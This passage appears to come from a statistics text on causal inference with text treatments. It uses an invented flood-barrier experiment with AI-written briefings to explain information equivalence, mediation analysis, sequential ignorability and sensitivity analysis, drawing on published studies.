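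A real experiment by political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer had a similar gap. They tested arguments for American support of the 2019 Hong Kong protesters, using short texts that combined two or three components. One argument was that the United States had already committed itself to Hong Kong's autonomy. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalysed the responses to see whether the position of that argument mattered. Everyone who read three sentences had received it, so Nakamura and Imai had nobody to compare them with and had to exclude them, which reduced the sample from 4,055 people to 2,085. Among the rest, the argument clearly shifted opinion when it came in the first sentence and had a much weaker effect in the second.

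Their method also changes the question to one that the data can answer. Instead of asking what would happen if every text had the argument in a given position, it asks what would happen if the argument became more or less likely there. If its current probability is $p$, the new probability is

$$\frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p}$$

where $\delta$ is a number that the researcher chooses. With $\delta = 2$, a probability of 20% becomes 33%, while a probability of 0% stays at 0%. The analysis therefore never needs a combination that can't occur. A town could ask in the same way what would happen if its AI delayed costs somewhat more often, though the answer wouldn't tell it the effect of delaying them every time.

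### Order, delay and exposure

Sentence order in a two-sentence text is a simple kind of timing, since the reader reaches the second sentence within seconds. Moving the engineers' estimate from 9:00 to 3:55, before a 4:00 vote, changes at least three things. The estimate comes after the other facts instead of before them (order), the panel votes five minutes after hearing it instead of seven hours (delay), and the panel has almost no time to discuss it (exposure). A main effect of "timing" combines all three, which might well work in opposite directions. For example, residents may remember a recent fact better but have no chance to question it.

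The town could vary order, with little change in delay or exposure, by putting the estimate at the beginning or the end of the same half-hour morning briefing. This still moves every other fact one place earlier or later, so the result reflects the order of all the facts, not just the position of the estimate. The town could vary delay by giving every panel an hour of discussion after the estimate, then holding the vote either at once or after a two-hour session on an unrelated subject. It could vary exposure by fixing the gap between estimate and vote at three hours and letting panels discuss the barrier for one or two of them. The extra hour of discussion would replace an hour of something else, because no schedule can lengthen discussion without either extending the gap or changing the other activities.

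### Facts can change beliefs about other facts

Changing only the selection of facts is also difficult, because readers use the facts they get to guess the ones they don't. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, using experiments that describe an imaginary situation and change one detail. In one, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version, this label also changed beliefs about all ten background characteristics the researchers asked about. For example, people who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich and more likely to be allied with the United States.

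Let $Z_i$ be the version that person $i$ reads and $B_i$ that person's beliefs about everything the researcher meant to hold fixed. The two versions are information equivalent if

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Information equivalence follows from a stronger assumption called the exclusion restriction, which says that the changed text affects the outcome only through the belief the researcher wants to study. Researchers can test information equivalence with placebo questions, which ask about things the change should not affect. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed published experiments based on imaginary scenarios and found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of them.

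They also compared three remedies. Telling people to think about the situation in the abstract did not help. Specifying more details, such as the country's trade and alliances, reduced the differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about the country's region, wealth or religion. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy. Its president either survived an assassination attempt and democracy continued, or died and the army took over. Using chance doesn't always remove every difference in beliefs, and some remained in another experiment where a lottery decided which employees got subsidised childcare. The researchers suggest that winners may have inferred that there were many places and losers that there were few. A failed placebo test doesn't always overturn a result, since every design in the nuclear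 weapons experiment led to the same broad conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

Whether the town needs information equivalence depends on what it wants to claim. In the factorial experiment, leaving the maintenance cost out of the staff's briefing raised support by 8 points. That is a valid estimate of the effect of leaving out the sentence, whatever residents infer from its presence or absence. But the town couldn't say that knowing the cost lowers support by 8 points, because residents who read that upkeep costs €2 million a year may also conclude that the barrier is huge or that construction will be expensive. To limit such guesses, the town could state the barrier's size and construction cost in every briefing.

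### Rewriting a text changes more than one feature

Ready-made alarming documents may differ from reassuring ones in more than tone, and so may briefings that an AI rewrites. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examine this problem using another experiment by Fong and Grimmer, in which 1,886 people read biographies of political candidates and rated them from 0 to 100. Biographies that mentioned military service could also differ from the others in length, education and family life.

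To adjust for these differences, Imai and Nakamura had a language model reproduce each biography and extracted the numbers that represent the text inside the model. They then trained a neural network to compress these numbers into a short summary of the other features that predict ratings, and compared biographies with similar summaries. They estimated that military service raised ratings by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points from the same ratings. Only 7% of the ratings were of candidates with military service, which makes any adjustment harder.

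Having a language model write new texts to order doesn't solve the problem by itself. Imai and Nakamura point out that the model has learned which words tend to occur together, so an instruction to change one concept may change others as well. Prompts that ask for more facts can also change how accurate those facts are. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly by changing a model's internal features while it wrote, but they warn that this is rarely "surgical" either. Researchers can adjust for the unwanted changes afterwards using a numerical description of each text. However, a detailed description also reveals whether the text contains the feature of interest, so no comparable texts without it remain, while a crude description misses some of the unwanted changes. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove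 the information about the feature from the description before adjusting.

If each condition has only one text, accidental differences between texts can't be separated from intended ones. In the Hong Kong experiment, Fong and Grimmer wrote many versions of each component, which gave over 500,000 possible texts. The town could write five versions of each of its eight briefings and give each version to six panels. If accidental differences between versions move support with a standard deviation of 3 points, they would raise the standard error of a main effect from 1.9 to 2.9 points with one text per condition, but only to 2.2 with five. But if the AI's alarming versions are always longer than its reassuring ones, writing more versions won't remove the bias from length.

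### The identifying conditions

Identifying conditions are the assumptions under which data can reveal a causal effect. Imai and Nakamura state them for one feature of a text. For three, let $x$ be a complete briefing with its schedule, let $f$, $s$ and $t$ be the settings of the three factors, and let $u$ be everything else about the briefing that affects the vote, such as its length. Then

$$Y_i(x) = Y_i\big(f(x),\, s(x),\, t(x),\, u(x)\big)$$

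The experiment still needs random assignment, uniform delivery and panels that don't influence one another. It must also meet the conditions below, the last of which applies only to claims about beliefs.

| Condition | What it requires | How a flood briefing could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate features | The text and schedule settle each factor's setting | Readers disagree about whether a sentence is alarming |
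| Separability | The town can change one factor while the others and $u$ stay the same | The alarming version is also longer |
| Overlap | Every combination in the comparison can occur | The design calls for a late version of an omitted fact |
| Information equivalence | A change leaves unrelated beliefs alone | Residents infer the size of the barrier from its upkeep |

Whether a feature can be changed on its own depends partly on how the researcher defines it. Nakamura and Imai give the example of a passage's ideological orientation, which nobody can change without also changing the passage's rhetoric and content. Those changes count as part of the treatment. The same would be true if the town defined its factor as "an alarming briefing" instead of a particular sentence.

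A severe failure of separability can show up in the data. A researcher can predict from a text's other features whether it contains the feature of interest, and if the predicted probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, the comparison lacks overlap. In simulations where Imai and Nakamura deliberately violated separability, every method they tested, including their own, performed poorly.

### How often AI summaries change tone or coverage

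The town could use AI summaries without much editing if they rarely altered their sources. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's classification differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. Nearly all the changes in news interviews were to or from neutral, and less than 1% of each model's summaries switched between positive and negative.

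Alessa and colleagues also divided each source into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each one. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than a set margin. This measures coverage indirectly and doesn't count omitted facts. The tone measure also combines the effects of wording and fact selection, since a summary can turn a positive review neutral by rewording the praise or dropping it.

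Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Larger models such as GPT-4 often framed the news more than human writers did. Even in health and science, where 31% of the human summaries were framed, many of the larger models had a higher rate. Systems trained further on such summaries framed the news less than their base versions did. A one-sentence summary must leave out most of an article, so these rates may not apply to a full briefing.

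Both studies tested models that were old by 2026, and newer models may do better or worse. Still, the results are a good reason to check each AI-written briefing instead of assuming the model followed an instruction to "change only the tone".

### Checking AI-written briefings

The town can run its checks before any panel meets. Two people who don't know the purpose of the experiment list every factual claim in each version, with its number, unit, date, source and degree of certainty. A third person then matches the lists. "Could flood" and "would flood" count as different claims because they differ in certainty. The lists should match completely for a framing pair and differ only in the maintenance cost for a selection pair. For a timing pair, the texts should be identical, and a log should record when each panel receives each fact.

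Blind raters then read one version each, without knowing that others exist. They rate its tone and answer questions about facts that it states or might imply. The raters should not be members of the panels, because questions about flooded homes could influence the vote. An invented report on the framing pair might look like this:

| Check | "700 would stay dry" | "300 would flood" |
|---|---|---|
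| Claims missing from the other version | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm, from 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Homes that raters expect to flood | 290 | 340 |
| Raters who think the engineers favour the barrier | 41% | 58% |

The difference in alarm is intended. The last two rows show leakage, even though the lists of claims match. The town could rewrite the sentences and test them again. If the differences in those rows remain, it should publish them with the result and describe the framing effect as the combined effect of the wording and the beliefs it suggests.

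If the town had many versions to check, it might use AI raters, but it would need to compare their labels with those of experts. Pastorino and Moosavi used a jury of three language models and had experts label 320 of the summaries. The experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury labelled as framed and in 16.3% of those it labelled as not framed. If the jury labels 50% of a system's summaries as framed, correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 47%. If it labels 10% as framed, the corrected estimate is 22%. The correction assumes that the jury makes the same errors with every system. The town would need its own expert sample because the error rates for flood briefings could be quite different.

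A small test can also miss leakage. Suppose 100 raters read each version and their estimates of flooded homes have a standard deviation of 80. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between versions then extends about 22 homes either way, so an observed difference of zero would still be compatible with leakage of 20 homes. To narrow the interval to 10 homes either way, the town would need about 490 raters for each version.

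## What does mediation analysis add, and what must it assume?

In the factorial experiment, the AI's wording, "300 would flood", raised support for the barrier by 9 points on average, but the town doesn't know how. Some residents may have formed a new belief, such as that the engineers favour the barrier. Others may have kept the same beliefs but given flood damage more weight against other uses of the money. The wording may also have changed the discussion, for example by prompting a resident whose house once flooded to talk about it, which persuaded people whom the briefing had not.

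The town would respond differently in each case. It could correct a mistaken belief about the engineers by stating that they make no recommendation, but that would not make a story less persuasive. The explanations also lead to different predictions. If the wording works only by prompting stories, it should have little effect on residents who read the briefing at home and vote by post.

Mediation analysis can estimate how much a mediator, such as a belief or a story, contributes to an effect. But it needs stronger assumptions than the factorial experiment did, and random assignment of the briefings doesn't guarantee that those assumptions hold.

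### Natural and controlled effects

Two of the briefings leave out the maintenance cost and give the engineers' estimate in the morning. Panels averaged 48% support with the staff's wording and 60% with the AI's, so the total effect of the wording in this comparison is 12 percentage points. The mediator in this example is whether any panel member describes having been flooded.

The notation follows *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010). Let $T$ be 1 for the AI's wording and 0 for the staff's. The mediator $M_i(t)$ is 1 if someone in panel $i$ would tell a flood story under wording $t$, and 0 otherwise. $Y_i(t,m)$ is the support that panel $i$ would reach under wording $t$ if the mediator had the value $m$. If nobody interferes with the conversation, the panel reaches $Y_i(t, M_i(t))$.

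| Wording | Mean support if nobody tells a story | Mean support if someone does | Panels where someone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's | 46% | 56% | 20% |
| AI's | 46% | 66% | 70% |

These invented support figures are averages over all the panels, including those where the conversation would have gone the other way. Assuming for now that the panels where someone tells a story are otherwise just like the rest, the staff's wording gives average support of 46 + 0.2 × 10 = 48, and the AI's gives 46 + 0.7 × 20 = 60.

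The controlled direct effect is the effect of the wording when the mediator is held at the same value in every panel, $E[Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)]$. It is zero if nobody tells a story and 10 points if someone always does. A town could try to produce either situation, for instance by asking members not to share personal experiences. But a controlled direct effect doesn't split the 12 points into parts, because it fixes whether someone tells a story instead of letting that depend on the wording.

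The natural effects keep those conversations. The natural indirect effect holds the wording fixed and changes the mediator from the value it would have had with the staff's wording to the value it would have had with the AI's. The natural direct effect changes the wording and holds the mediator at one of those two values:

$$\delta(t) = E[Y(t, M(1)) - Y(t, M(0))] \qquad \zeta(t) = E[Y(1, M(t)) - Y(0, M(t))]$$

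To see why they add up to the total effect, add and subtract the same term:

$$Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0)) = \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{direct}}$$

In the example, panels that read the AI's wording but told stories only as often as staff-wording panels would average 46 + 0.2 × 20 = 50% support. The indirect effect is therefore 60 − 50 = 10 points, and the direct effect is 50 − 48 = 2 points.

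The same total can also be divided another way. Panels with the staff's wording and the AI's frequency of stories would average 53%, which makes the indirect effect 5 points and the direct effect 7. The two divisions differ because of an interaction: a story changes more votes after the AI's wording than after the staff's. Without it, both divisions would give the same numbers.

### The two regressions

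Researchers usually estimate these effects with a method that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised in 1986. It fits two linear regressions, one for the mediator and one for the outcome:

$$M_i = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 T_i + \varepsilon_{i2} \qquad\qquad Y_i = \alpha_3 + \beta_3 T_i + \gamma M_i + \varepsilon_{i3}$$

$\beta_2$ measures how much the wording changes the mediator, and $\gamma$ measures how support differs between panels with the same wording but different values of the mediator. Their product, $\beta_2\gamma$, is the estimated indirect effect. Adding the direct effect, $\beta_3$, gives the total effect.

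Baron and Kenny also told researchers to check first that the treatment affects the outcome at all. Imai and colleagues point out that this check is unnecessary, because an indirect effect can exist even when the total effect is zero. For example, if the AI's wording prompted stories that raised support by 5 points, but also annoyed residents enough to lower it by 5 points, the total effect would be zero.

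In the flood example, $\beta_2$ is 0.5 because the AI's wording raises the proportion of panels with a story from 20% to 70%. If the town fits the two regressions to equal numbers of panels with each wording, $\gamma$ is about 15.7, between the story's effects of 10 and 20 points. The indirect effect is then 7.8 points and the direct effect 4.2. This division matches neither of the correct ones. Adding a term $\kappa T_i M_i$ to the second regression fixes this. The indirect effect becomes $\beta_2(\gamma + \kappa t)$, which is 5 points with the staff's wording and 10 with the AI's.

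An estimated indirect effect is also less precise than it may look, because both coefficients have sampling error. The variance of the product is approximately $\beta_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\gamma) + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_2)$. With 30 panels for each wording and the 15-point standard deviation assumed earlier, the estimate of 7.8 points would have a standard error of about 2.7.

Simulation works for outcomes such as a panel's yes-or-no decision, where multiplying coefficients doesn't generally work. The researcher fits one model for the mediator and another for the outcome, then draws a value of the mediator for each panel under each wording. The outcome model predicts a decision from each draw, with the wording held fixed. The average difference between the two predictions is the indirect effect.

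### What random assignment secures

The regressions estimate causal effects only if two kinds of comparison are fair. Imai and colleagues call the combined requirement sequential ignorability:

$$\{Y_i(t',m),\, M_i(t)\} \perp T_i \mid X_i \qquad\qquad Y_i(t',m) \perp M_i(t) \mid T_i = t,\; X_i$$

Here $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $X_i$ is whatever the researcher measured before the treatment. The left-hand condition requires that panels with different wordings be comparable. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) notes that this condition holds whenever researchers randomise the treatment, so the town's lottery satisfies it.

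The right-hand condition requires that, among panels with the same wording and the same measured background, the mediator (whether a panel heard a flood story) is as good as randomly assigned. The lottery does nothing to ensure this. Panels where someone tells a story are likely to have more members who have been flooded, and those members may want the barrier whether or not anyone talks about it. It must also be possible, with either wording, for a panel to hear a story or not hear one, or there would be nothing to compare.

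The condition must hold even when $t$ and $t'$ are different wordings, which makes it unusually hard to check. The indirect effect of 10 points depends on $Y(1, M(0))$, the support of a panel that reads the AI's wording but has the conversation it would have had after reading the staff's. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) say in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* that such an outcome can't be observed even in principle, because no unit (here, a panel) can be in the treatment and control conditions at once.

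The town could not stage the combination by giving a panel the staff's wording, recording whether anyone tells a story, and then starting again with the AI's wording, because the members would remember the first round. Asking someone to tell a story, or to keep quiet, would set $m$ to a chosen value without revealing what the panel would have done unprompted. A story told on request may also persuade people less than a spontaneous one, which would violate the notation's assumption that only the mediator's value matters, not how it came about.

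Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Imai and colleagues cite Donald Rubin among those uncomfortable with inferences about quantities that nobody can observe, and Judea Pearl among those who consider them important for policy and science. The town could avoid the issue by estimating only a controlled direct effect, but it would then learn what happens when it silences everyone's stories, not how its briefing worked.

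### A mediator that does nothing

A small example shows how badly the regressions can fail when the condition on the mediator doesn't hold. Let $M$ now be a panel's average worry about flooding, and let $U$ be its members' past experience of floods, which nobody recorded. Half of the panels get the AI's wording at random. The truth, in arbitrary units, is

$$M = T + U + e \qquad\qquad Y = T + 2U$$

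where $e$ stands for other influences on worry. $U$ and $e$ are independent of each other and of $T$, and each has a variance of 1. Worry doesn't appear in the equation for support, so changing it would change no votes. The wording raises support by 1 unit, none of it through worry.

The mediator regression correctly finds that the AI's wording raises worry by 1 unit. The outcome regression then compares panels that had the same wording. Among those panels, worry has a variance of 2, and flood experience accounts for half of it. A panel with 1 unit more worry than average therefore tends to have half a unit more flood experience, which gives it 2 × ½ = 1 unit more support:

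$$\gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U+e,\; 2U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U+e)} = \frac{2}{2} = 1$$

| Effect of the wording | Truth | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect, through worry | 0 | 1 |
| Direct | 1 | 0 |

The analysis attributes the whole effect to worry. More panels wouldn't correct this, because the estimates approach these values as the sample grows. With the lottery, the estimates of the total effect and the effect on worry are both correct. The error is in the estimated effect of worry on support, since nobody randomised worry.

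If the town had asked members about past floods before the briefing, it could have added $U$ to the outcome regression. The coefficient on worry would have fallen to 0, and that on the wording would have risen to 1. It would make sense to record members' flood experience, opinion of the barrier and concern about local taxes before anyone reads anything. But the answers can't prove that the questionnaire covered everything relevant.

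Some confounders are a problem even if the town measures them. Suppose the AI's wording leads panels to spend more time on flood damage, and this time increases both worry and support. Time spent on damage is then a post-treatment confounder, a variable that the treatment changes and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Sequential ignorability, as stated above, allows adjustment only for variables measured before the treatment. Imai and colleagues explain that with a post-treatment confounder, the natural effects can't be recovered without a further assumption. One option is to assume that the direct effect of the wording is the same at every level of worry, though some researchers have considered this unrealistic.

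Earlier work used "sequential ignorability" for a condition that does allow adjustment for such variables. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) reports that James Robins and Thomas Richardson object to the newer use of the name for this reason. A reader of a paper that uses the phrase should therefore check which variables the analysis adjusts for.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

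The data can't show whether the condition on the mediator holds, so Imai and colleagues propose asking how badly it would have to fail to overturn a result. Their sensitivity analysis uses $\rho$, the correlation between the error terms $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$, which contain everything that affects worry or support apart from the variables in the regressions. If a hidden cause such as flood experience affects both worry and support, the errors are correlated. If sequential ignorability holds, $\rho$ is zero.

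For any assumed $\rho$, the indirect effect is

$$\delta = \frac{\beta_2\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left\{\tilde\rho - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}$$

The other quantities come from two simple regressions, one of support on wording and one of worry on wording. Their residuals have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, respectively, and a correlation of $\tilde\rho$. In the example, these are 2, 1.41 and 0.71.

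| Assumed $\rho$ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.58 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.71 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | −1.06 | 2.06 |

The indirect effect is zero exactly when $\rho$ equals $\tilde\rho$, which a researcher can calculate from the residuals alone. Here 0.71 is also the true value of $\rho$, because the errors are $U+e$ and $2U$, whose correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$. But the town cannot learn this from its data, because every value of $\rho$ between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well. In principle, then, the indirect effect could be any number.

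Choosing a plausible $\rho$ takes knowledge of the subject. Translating the correlation into the strength of a hidden cause can help. $\rho^2$ equals the share of the leftover variation in the mediator that the hidden cause explains, multiplied by the share of the leftover variation in the outcome that it explains. In the example, flood experience explains 50% of the leftover variation in worry and all of it in support, so $\rho^2 = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and $\rho$ is about 0.71.

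Imai and colleagues applied the method to a framing experiment published by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley in 1997, in which 136 students watched a local newscast with a story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The students then rated their tolerance for the Klan's speeches and rallies on seven-point scales. The public order version reduced tolerance by 0.54 points, although the 95% confidence interval, −1.21 to 0.13, includes zero. The estimated indirect effect through the importance that students gave to public order was −0.51 points, with an interval of −0.97 to −0.05.

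The researchers randomised the newscast but only measured the attitude to public order. In the sensitivity analysis, the indirect effect stays negative unless the correlation $\rho$ is below −0.68. A hidden cause would produce that correlation if it explained 68% of the leftover variation in both the attitude to public order and tolerance for the rally, and pushed them in opposite directions. Political ideology is the most obvious candidate, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make $\rho$ positive and the true indirect effect more strongly negative than the estimate. A hidden cause could also make $\rho$ negative. For example, students who were generally nervous about unrest might have valued order more and tolerated the rally less.

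Imai and colleagues consider the Klan study's finding relatively robust. However, the breaking point in the worked example is slightly farther from zero, at 0.71, even though the true indirect effect there is zero. A distant breaking point is reassuring only if there are good reasons to think that no hidden cause is that strong. The analysis also covers only hidden causes that precede the treatment, so it can't rule out the problem of panels spending more time on damage.

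### Is one experiment ever enough?

Some researchers doubt that better statistics can solve these problems. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, welcomed the growing use of experiments to study mediation because non-experimental analyses are likely to be biased, but argued that experiments also face problems that arise mainly in mediation research. In a companion article, Green and colleagues concluded that even sophisticated experiments can't answer questions about mediation without strong assumptions, and that researchers need an extensive programme of experiments instead of a single study.

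One difficulty is that panels can respond differently. Suppose in 60 of every 100 panels, the AI's wording prompts a flood story that wouldn't otherwise have come up. In these panels, a story lowers support by 5 points, perhaps because the speaker adds that the last flood defences failed. In the other 40 panels, nobody tells a story whichever wording the AI uses, although a story would raise support by 20 points.

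The town could run one experiment that varies the wording and another that varies whether a story is told. The wording raises the proportion of panels with a story by 60 percentage points. A story raises support by 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 20 = 5 points on average. Multiplying the two results gives an indirect effect of +3 points. The true indirect effect is −3 points, because the wording adds a story only in the 60 panels where stories lower support. Both averages are correct, but they don't show how a story affects the particular panels where the wording adds one.

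Replying to the critics in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) accept this point. They state that randomising both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to identify a mechanism, and that no statistical method can recover information missing from the data. But they consider mechanisms too important to abandon, so they recommend stating the assumptions, estimating the effects under them, running a sensitivity analysis and looking for research designs that assume less. In *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, Imai and Yamamoto (2013) reanalysed three framing experiments and found that the original conclusions depended heavily on assuming that the mechanisms didn't affect one another.

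The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both think that an ordinary experiment with a measured mediator can't establish a mechanism without assumptions that the data can't confirm. They differ over whether an estimate that depends on such assumptions is worth publishing. It might be worth publishing for a town choosing between two repairs to a briefing, as long as the town then tests the repair that looks better on that estimate.

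### Checking only whether the mediator moved

Many researchers avoid mediation analysis because of its assumptions and run a simpler test instead. They check whether the treatment changed the mediator and, if it did, treat the mediator as part of the explanation. Blackwell and colleagues call this an intermediate outcome test. They examined 487 empirical papers published in three leading political science journals in 2022 and 2023 and found that 161 included a quantitative test of a mechanism. Roughly 40% of those used an intermediate outcome test, while only 16 used formal mediation analysis.

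In one of their examples, an experiment in Chile, Balcells, Palanza and Voytas (2022) randomly assigned some students to an hour-long tour of a museum about the victims of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. The students who went reported stronger emotions and more support for democratic institutions, and the researchers concluded that the emotional experience was an important pathway. But the experiment shows only that the tour affected both emotions and political attitudes, not that the emotions changed the attitudes. In the example with flood experience, the wording also raised both worry and support, even though worry had no effect on support.

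A negative result isn't conclusive either. Suppose the AI's wording prompts a story in 30% of panels and prevents one in another 30%. If stories raise support by 10 points in the first group and lower it by 10 in the second, the wording raises average support by 6 points entirely through stories. A test that only measured how often panels told stories would miss this effect, because the overall proportion wouldn't change.

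To rule out cases like this, researchers have to assume that the treatment moves the mediator in the same direction for everyone it affects, which Blackwell and colleagues call monotonicity. If this holds and the treatment has no average effect on the mediator, there is no indirect effect through the mediator. In the simple case they study, where the mediator is either present or absent, a small average effect on the mediator also limits the size of the average indirect effect.

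Even with monotonicity, the test can't establish that a mechanism exists. In the example with 60 and 40 panels, the wording never prevents a story, and stories raise support on average, yet the indirect effect is negative. Blackwell and colleagues prove more generally that the test can't determine the sign of the indirect effect, even if researchers assume that the mediator has a positive average effect on the outcome. They call it "assumption smuggling" when researchers present such conclusions next to well-supported experimental findings without stating the extra assumptions.

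Monotonicity can't be tested in general, but researchers can look for evidence against it. Blackwell and colleagues suggest methods that search for subgroups in which the treatment has different effects. In the flood experiment, the town might find that the AI's wording made stories more common in riverside panels and less common in panels from higher ground. That would refute monotonicity, but failing to find such opposite effects would not prove it.

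### AI teammates with different personas

Two studies of groups working with AI show how much these assumptions can matter. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. The groups ranked survival equipment, discussed an ethical dilemma or invented a film plot. Some groups included one or two AI teammates with either a supportive or a contrarian persona. Participants were not told that any teammate might be an AI.

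The researchers randomised the groups' composition and the personas, so the total effects have a sound basis. Groups with two people and one contrarian AI reported psychological safety (feeling able to speak up and take risks) 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups did, and independent raters scored their discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower.

To explain these effects, Yan and colleagues measured nine features of the AI's language with a dictionary-based word count, including positive emotion, conflict and politeness. They averaged each feature over the AI's messages in a group and used all nine averages as mediators. The treatment in this analysis was the proportion of a group's AI teammates that were contrarian.

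| Outcome | Indirect effect through the nine features (95% interval) | Direct effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.09 (−0.34 to 0.16) | −0.56 (−0.86 to −0.25) |
| Discussion quality | −0.25 (−0.51 to 0.02) | −0.89 (−1.20 to −0.61) |

By the point estimates, about 22% of the effect on discussion quality went through the measured language, though the interval for that part just includes zero. The largest single contribution, −0.42, came from the contrarian AI's less positive emotional language.

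The researchers didn't randomise the AI's language features. Each persona's instructions strongly influenced the AI's language, but so did the conversation, since the AI read the chat before responding. A friendly group could have drawn warmer messages from the AI and also had a better discussion for reasons unrelated to those messages. Because the persona probably affected how friendly the people were, friendliness may well be a post-treatment confounder. The raters also scored discussion quality from the same chats that contained the AI's messages, and the AI's tone in minute eight can't have caused a good exchange in minute two.

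Yan and colleagues also adjusted for how well participants had detected the AI, which they measured after the discussion. Sequential ignorability doesn't allow this kind of adjustment, but detection didn't differ significantly between conditions, so the adjustment may have done little harm. Their sensitivity analyses left out the correction for message length, allowed for a curved relationship between persona and language, and included only the groups of two people and one AI. Unlike the error-correlation method, none of these analyses varied the strength of a hidden cause.

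They suggest that the contrarian persona reduced psychological safety mainly through "non-linguistic or unmeasured relational processes", such as disrupted turn-taking. The direct effect is compatible with that, but it includes everything the nine features miss, which can include language. For example, a teammate can reject someone's idea in calm, polite words that a dictionary scores as neutral. Both personas also followed the same posting schedule, so differences in the AI's own timing are a less likely explanation.

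### Unequal access to AI

The other study, *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (Han and Ren, 2025), compared 60 two-person teams in which both members, only one or neither had access to generative AI. Teams in which only one member had access did the best work and finished fastest.

Han and Ren attribute the better work to a chain of two mediators. Unequal access led to more negative social and emotional exchanges between teammates, which increased the differences in how they thought about the task, and those differences improved the result. They attribute the faster work to more concentrated and uneven questioning.

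Access to AI was assigned, but the arguments, questions and differences in thinking arose within the teams. Each link after the first therefore needs its own assumption about hidden causes. For example, two people with strong and different expertise might argue more, think more differently and produce better work, even if the arguing contributed nothing. Chance is also a concern with so few teams. In a sample of 60, two unrelated variables would have a correlation beyond ±0.25 about one time in twenty.

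A manager could act on the comparison between conditions by trying to give one member of each pair access to AI. A manager who provoked arguments in the hope of better work would be relying on the mediation analysis being right, and Han and Ren didn't assign any team to argue.

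## What if one channel works through another?

The AI in the flood example answers residents' questions through the day, so its wording in the morning can affect which facts it gives in the afternoon. Residents who read that 300 homes would flood may ask about damage, and the AI's answers will then contain more facts about damage and fewer about cost. Part of the effect of framing would then come through selection. If the town assigned the morning wording at random, it could estimate the wording's total effect, including any part that came through the later answers, but it could not tell how large that part was.

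Mediators can affect one another in the same way. Suppose the AI's wording leads residents to believe that the engineers favour the barrier, and this belief makes flooding seem more important. The town wants to know how much of the wording's effect on votes works through perceived importance. But the belief may also change votes directly, because some residents defer to engineers. That makes the belief a post-treatment confounder, like the time that panels spent on flood damage.

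Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that even a well-controlled randomised experiment can't exclude such confounders. They may be the norm in some fields. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* reports that health inequalities researchers can rarely assume they are absent, because people's social and economic circumstances affect almost every part of their lives.

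### How an early fact changes what members say later

In a group, a fact that arrives early can change which facts members think to mention later. Some panels differ only in whether the morning briefing includes the barrier's maintenance cost of €2 million a year. Hearing this cost may start a conversation about local taxes, which may prompt someone in the afternoon to propose cheaper flood doors for individual homes. The town wants to know how much of the 8-point effect of omitting the cost comes from keeping this proposal out of the discussion.

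| Briefing | Panels that discuss taxes in the morning | Panels where someone proposes flood doors | Mean support for the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the maintenance cost | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Leaves it out | 40% | 40% | 48% |

In this invented example, someone proposes flood doors in 70% of the panels that discuss taxes and in 20% of the others, whichever briefing they had. The tax discussion and the proposal each lower support by 10 points. Leaving out the cost makes the proposal 20 percentage points less common, so 0.2 × 10 = 2 of the 8 points come through the proposal. Another 4 come from the tax discussion by itself, and the remaining 2 come from neither.

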